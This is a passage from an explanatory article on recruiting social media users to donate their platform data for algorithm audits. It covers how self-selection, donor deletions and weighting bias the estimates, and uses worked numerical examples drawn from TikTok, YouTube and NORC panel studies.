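The share of left-leaning people was 16 percentage points higher among student donors than among all the students surveyed, and the gap in the panel was 8 points. People with good technical skills were also overrepresented among donors, by 11 points among students and 14 in the panel. The share of politically interested people was 19 points higher among student donors, but there was no clear difference in the panel. Panel donors used all four platforms more often than other respondents and worried less about privacy.

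Age, gender, education and income made no consistent difference. This should worry auditors, because political interest and frequent use probably affect a person's feed at least as much as gender does. A team could match its donors to the population by age, gender and education and still collect feeds that are not typical of that population.

Frequent use didn't predict donation in every study. Keusch and colleagues found no difference in how often donors and non-donors used Facebook. People who trusted university researchers were more willing to donate and more likely to succeed in doing so. Among those willing, people who distrusted Facebook were also more likely to complete the donation, perhaps out of curiosity about what the company knew about them. An audit of Facebook could therefore overrepresent people who distrust the company.

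*Leveraging Data Donations for Communication Research* (Pfiffner and Friemel, 2023) surveyed 833 members of a Swiss panel about an imaginary project on how recommendation algorithms influence people. Only about 10% had heard the term "data donation". On a seven-point scale, respondents' average willingness to donate was below the midpoint for most kinds of data but above it for YouTube data. They were least willing to share lists of friends and followers.

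The strongest predictor of people's willingness to donate was how sensitive they considered the data, followed by how useful they thought it would be to the project, and then by how confident they were that they could request and submit it. This is somewhat encouraging for auditors, since a list of recommended videos is plainly relevant to a study of recommendations and many people consider it less private than their friendships. However, nobody in the survey had to donate anything, and the studies in the table show how much can go wrong after people say they are willing.

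### What invitations, help and payment change

Researchers have tried several ways to persuade more people to donate, mostly without success. Keusch and colleagues told half their participants that donated data would make their survey answers more valuable, and the other half that the answers would be less valuable without it. The wording made no difference. Hase and Haim offered some people a personal analysis of their media use and showed others a video about how donations could help society address problems such as fake news, but neither raised the donation rate.

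Personal help did not raise the donation rate either. Among the students, 24% of those who received only written instructions donated, compared with 19% of those who had help requesting their data and 16% of those who had help uploading it. The sample was too small to show that help puts people off. The team had also made the help compulsory, so students had to meet a researcher or make an appointment, and optional help might do better.

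*Frame and Motivate*, an experiment with more than 2,000 German users of YouTube, Instagram or LinkedIn, found that significantly more people began the study when the invitation described it as data donation research. Once they had begun, they were no more likely to donate than people who thought they were joining an ordinary survey. Mentioning data donation in the invitation can still produce more donors in total, because more people reach the donation request.

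Following up with people who refuse also helps a little. In *Can tailored recruitment messaging increase digital trace data donation compliance?*, de León, Votta and colleagues (2025) asked 5,595 people to donate. When they answered the specific objections of those who refused, 5% of them changed their minds and 28% agreed to be contacted again. Messages written in advance for people with low digital skills or little trust in science had no statistically significant effect.

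Payment has worked better, and Hase and Haim cite several studies in which it increased participation. But it can also change who takes part, as Zannettou and colleagues suspected when they found that so many of their donors lived in Africa. An incentive that doubles the number of donors will make an estimate more precise, but not necessarily more accurate.

### How self-selection biases an estimate

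Let *Y* be the outcome an auditor wants to average, such as the political share of each user's feed, and let *π* be each user's probability of donating. The expected error in the donors' average is approximately:

bias = Cov(*π*, *Y*) / E(*π*)

The numerator is the covariance, which is positive if people with high values of *Y* are more likely to donate and negative if they are less likely. The denominator is the average probability of donating. The bias is zero if *π* and *Y* are unrelated, however few people donate.

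Suppose half of all users are interested in politics. Political videos make up 8% of their feeds and 2% of everyone else's, so the true average is 5%. If 15% of the interested users and 5% of the others donate, then every 2,000 users will include 150 interested donors and 50 uninterested ones. The donors' average is (150 × 8% + 50 × 2%)/200, or 6.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points too high. The formula gives the same error, since the covariance of 0.0015 divided by the average donation probability of 0.10 is 0.015.

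If a better reward doubled both donation rates, to 30% and 10%, the donors would still include three interested people for every uninterested one, so the estimate would still be 6.5%. If the researchers instead raised only the uninterested users' rate, from 5% to 10%, the estimate would fall to 5.6%. Recruiting more of the people least likely to donate therefore improves accuracy more than raising everyone's donation rate.

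A larger sample can make the problem worse because it shrinks the margin of error but leaves the bias unchanged, so researchers become more confident in a wrong estimate. With 347 donors, the researchers in this example would report roughly 6.5%, plus or minus half a point. With 34,700, they would report about the same figure with a margin of about 0.05 points.

People sometimes decline to donate data for reasons directly connected to what a study measures. In Hase and Haim's study of how people engaged with news on social media, some students told interviewers that they would not donate data from platforms they never used for news, because they considered that data "unimportant". Leaving out their data would make news use look more common than it was. An invitation to a study of political videos on TikTok could likewise discourage people whose feeds contain none. Researchers could reduce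 this risk by explaining that empty or boring feeds are just as useful.

### Who donated the TikTok histories

Zannettou and colleagues aimed their advertisements at the United States, but of the 96% of donors who answered their survey, 52% were in Africa, 32% were in North or Central America, and only 3% were in Europe. Ninety-one percent were 34 or younger, and more than half had at least a bachelor's degree.

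The sample therefore represents neither American TikTok users, whom the advertisements were meant to reach, nor TikTok users worldwide. Only about 107 donors were in North or Central America. Even if they were a random sample of American users and none had seen a particular harmful video, by the rule of three up to 2.8% of American users could have seen it. About 30 donors were 35 or older, too few to describe that age group.

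It's also unclear how anyone could correct the sample. The team could not tell whether each donor had heard about the study on Facebook, on Twitter or elsewhere, so it had no list of invited people to compare the donors with. Because TikTok uses location and language to choose videos, an average across donors from Nigeria and the United States may describe neither country.

The finding that daily viewing doubled over 80 days compares donors with their own earlier behaviour, so their nationality matters less than it would for an estimate of how much people watch. But the size of the increase could still differ among older people or in Europe. The paper mostly reports results for "participants", which is accurate, although its list of main findings also generalises about "TikTok users".

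### Donors who delete entries

People can also bias a study by removing some of their data after they decide to take part. Wedel and Ohme measured this by asking the same German panel for data in late summer 2024 and again in early 2025. In the first round, 297 of 2,318 people donated data from at least one of four platforms. In the second, 162 of the remaining 1,159 did.

Of the first-round donors, 68% did not donate again. The losses were worse for individual platforms, because people could choose a different one each time. TikTok had 49 donors in the first round and 25 in the second, but only eight people gave TikTok data in both, which leaves eight cases for studying how individual TikTok feeds changed between the rounds.

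Only 40 donors (13%) deleted anything in the first round and 17 (10%) in the second, but those who did usually removed a lot. Within the types of data they edited, TikTok donors deleted an average of 43% of the entries in the first round and 50% in the second. The averages were 68% and 93% for Instagram, 80% for Facebook in the first round, and much lower for YouTube, at 26% and 15%.

The records donors deleted were mostly searches, comments, login or location records, and the names of accounts they followed or that followed them. Nobody deleted any of their TikTok watch history, likes or shares. Wedel and Ohme think this is because those records contain only times and links, which reveal nothing until someone opens them. This makes the data more complete, but donors may have overlooked what the links could reveal. A tool that displayed each video's title might lead to more deletions.

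The evidence about watch histories is also limited. Only 66 different people donated TikTok data, so by the rule of three up to 4.5% of similar donors might delete some of their history. The researchers also counted a donation as successful only if it contained a watch history, so the figures would exclude anyone who deleted all of theirs.

Deletions elsewhere in the file can still distort an audit. Researchers use the list of followed accounts to count the videos that came from accounts the donor follows. Suppose those accounts supply 10% of Mara's feed and she deletes half of them from the list. If the deleted accounts supplied as many of her videos as the rest, only 5% of her feed will appear to come from accounts she follows, and TikTok will seem to rely more on its own suggestions than it does.

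Few returning donors deleted data, apparently because the less trusting ones had already dropped out. Of the 40 people who deleted data in the first round, 37 did not donate again, and the other three deleted data again when they returned. If growing trust were the explanation, we would expect some of the 40 to have donated in the second round without deleting anything.

People who deleted data were younger than other donors, with an average age of 31 compared with 38. They did not differ significantly in gender, education or political position. Excluding incomplete files will therefore remove younger people disproportionately. If researchers keep these files, they need to check which parts are missing.

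### Recruiting from a random panel

A probability panel gives researchers a more representative pool to recruit from than advertisements do. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits its AmeriSpeak panel by selecting American households at random and contacting them by mail, email, telephone or in person. The selection covers about 97% of households. The German panels in the studies above, by contrast, consist of people who signed up themselves.

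For its study of online gambling content, NORC surveyed 3,208 panel members in August 2024, December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 2,557 used a relevant platform, 831 agreed to donate and 363 did. The analysis used only data from the week before each donation. This loses little precision when estimating an average, because additional weeks from the same people add much less information than additional people.

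The panel began as a random sample, but some selected households never joined and some members did not answer surveys. Counting both groups, NORC reported a cumulative response rate of 7.7% for a separate AmeriSpeak survey. At that response rate and the gambling study's donation rates, about nine in every 1,000 people originally selected would become donors. NORC's published margins of error, 3.8 and 2.9 points, apply to the surveys and not to the much smaller group of donors.

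Donation rates may also vary between rounds. In the pilot that Emery describes, apparently the August 2024 survey, about 200 of roughly 800 people with accounts donated, or one in four. That leaves about 160 donors among the 1,688 eligible people in the later surveys, or one in ten. NORC had added TikTok by then, but its report doesn't explain why the rate fell.

The Dutch exercise study shows that random recruitment doesn't guarantee typical donors. Its panel members came from a random sample of the population register, and nearly 90% of those invited answered the survey. Yet the 256 people who donated reported better health and fewer limitations than the whole sample, as well as more physical activity, which the researchers wanted to measure.

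A panel's main advantage is that researchers can measure part of this bias by comparing the survey answers of people who donate with those of people who don't. Questions about political interest, technical skills and time spent on the platform are especially useful, provided researchers ask them before mentioning donation.

Tracking records can sometimes show whether donors and non-donors visited different sites. Keusch and colleagues' Facebook participants already had tracking software on their devices, although the team did not use those records in its analysis of who donated. Researchers can also compare people who donated at once with those who agreed only after a reminder or a second request. If the reluctant donors' feeds contain half as many political videos as the immediate donors' feeds, the feeds of people who never donated may contain even fewer.

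### Weighting and its limits

Weighting gives more influence to donors from underrepresented groups. In the earlier example, the interested users made up three quarters of the donors but only half of the population. If researchers know this, they can give the two groups equal weight and recover the true figure, (8% + 2%)/2 = 5%.

Weighting works only if the donors in each group resemble the non-donors in the same group. Suppose interested people who donate have feeds that are 10% political, while the average for all interested people is 8%. The weighted estimate is then 6%, which is closer to the truth but still wrong. The researchers couldn't detect the remaining error from the donations, which don't include non-donors' feeds. Hase and Haim warn that such corrections often depend on assumptions nobody can test.

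Researchers also need to weight by the right traits. NORC weights its surveys by age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, and education. These are sensible choices with reliable census figures, but they leave out technical skills and political interest, which distinguished donors in Hase and Haim's samples. No census records how interested TikTok users are in politics, so researchers who want to weight by political interest have to take the figure from another survey.

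Weighting also makes estimates less precise. In the separate AmeriSpeak survey, NORC reported a design effect of 1.81, so its 1,144 respondents gave about the same precision as a simple random sample of 630 people. Donation samples can lose much more precision. Only about 1% of Garimella's 285 YouTube donors, or about three people, were 65 or older. If that age group made up a fifth of the population, each of the three would have to represent nearly 7% of the population. By the formula for unequal weights, the effective sample would shrink from 285 people to about 64, and one older donor with unusual viewing habits could visibly change the national estimate.

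Weighting cannot make a sample represent a group that has no donors. Researchers have to recruit donors from that group or leave it out of their conclusions.

Without assumptions about non-donors, the range of possible answers is very wide. Suppose that 14% of eligible panel members donate and 20% of the donors have seen a certain gambling advertisement. If none of the non-donors saw it, the true share of eligible members who did is 2.8%, and if all of them saw it, the share is almost 89%. The truth is probably far from both extremes, but only a judgement about how closely donors resemble non-donors can narrow the range.

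### Claims that don't need a representative sample

The lower end of that range still shows that at least 2.8% of the eligible panel members saw the advertisement, whatever the non-donors' feeds contained. A minimum like this is sometimes all an auditor needs. If a platform says it never shows gambling advertisements to people who have opted out, one well-documented case disproves the claim, and a few dozen show that the case was not a rare accident. Although its panel contained far too few Trump voters, The Markup could still show that Facebook was recommending political groups after promising to stop.

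If no volunteer has seen a harmful video, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the people most likely to be shown one may be the least likely to donate. Most of the German TikTok donors before the 2025 election supported the Greens or the Left Party, so their data could not establish that right-wing users were safe from extreme recommendations.

Experiments can produce valid results with unrepresentative donors. If researchers randomly divide 400 volunteers between two versions of a feed, the difference between the groups is a fair estimate of the effect of changing the feed on those volunteers, even if all of them are students. Applying that estimate to retired people requires assuming that they would react the same way.

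For descriptive studies, it is often safest to choose a smaller population before recruiting. A team with money for 400 donors could study first-time voters in one city and work hard to reach those who are bored by politics. The results would not describe the rest of the country, but the percentages would be more meaningful than those from 400 people scattered across several continents.

Existence claims require accurate data but not a representative sample. A program that wrongly labels one harmless video in 10,000 as extremist would produce about 920 false cases in a collection of 9.2 million views. Someone therefore has to watch the videos behind the claim and check, as far as the records allow, that the platform recommended them and the donor did not search for them.

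Researchers can also miss relevant content. NORC used nearly 200 keyword criteria to find gambling content, then checked 100 flagged items and 100 unflagged ones. Even if none of the unflagged items in the sample concerned gambling, by the rule of three up to 3% of all unflagged items still could. Because gambling makes up only a small part of most feeds, these missed items could outnumber the ones found.
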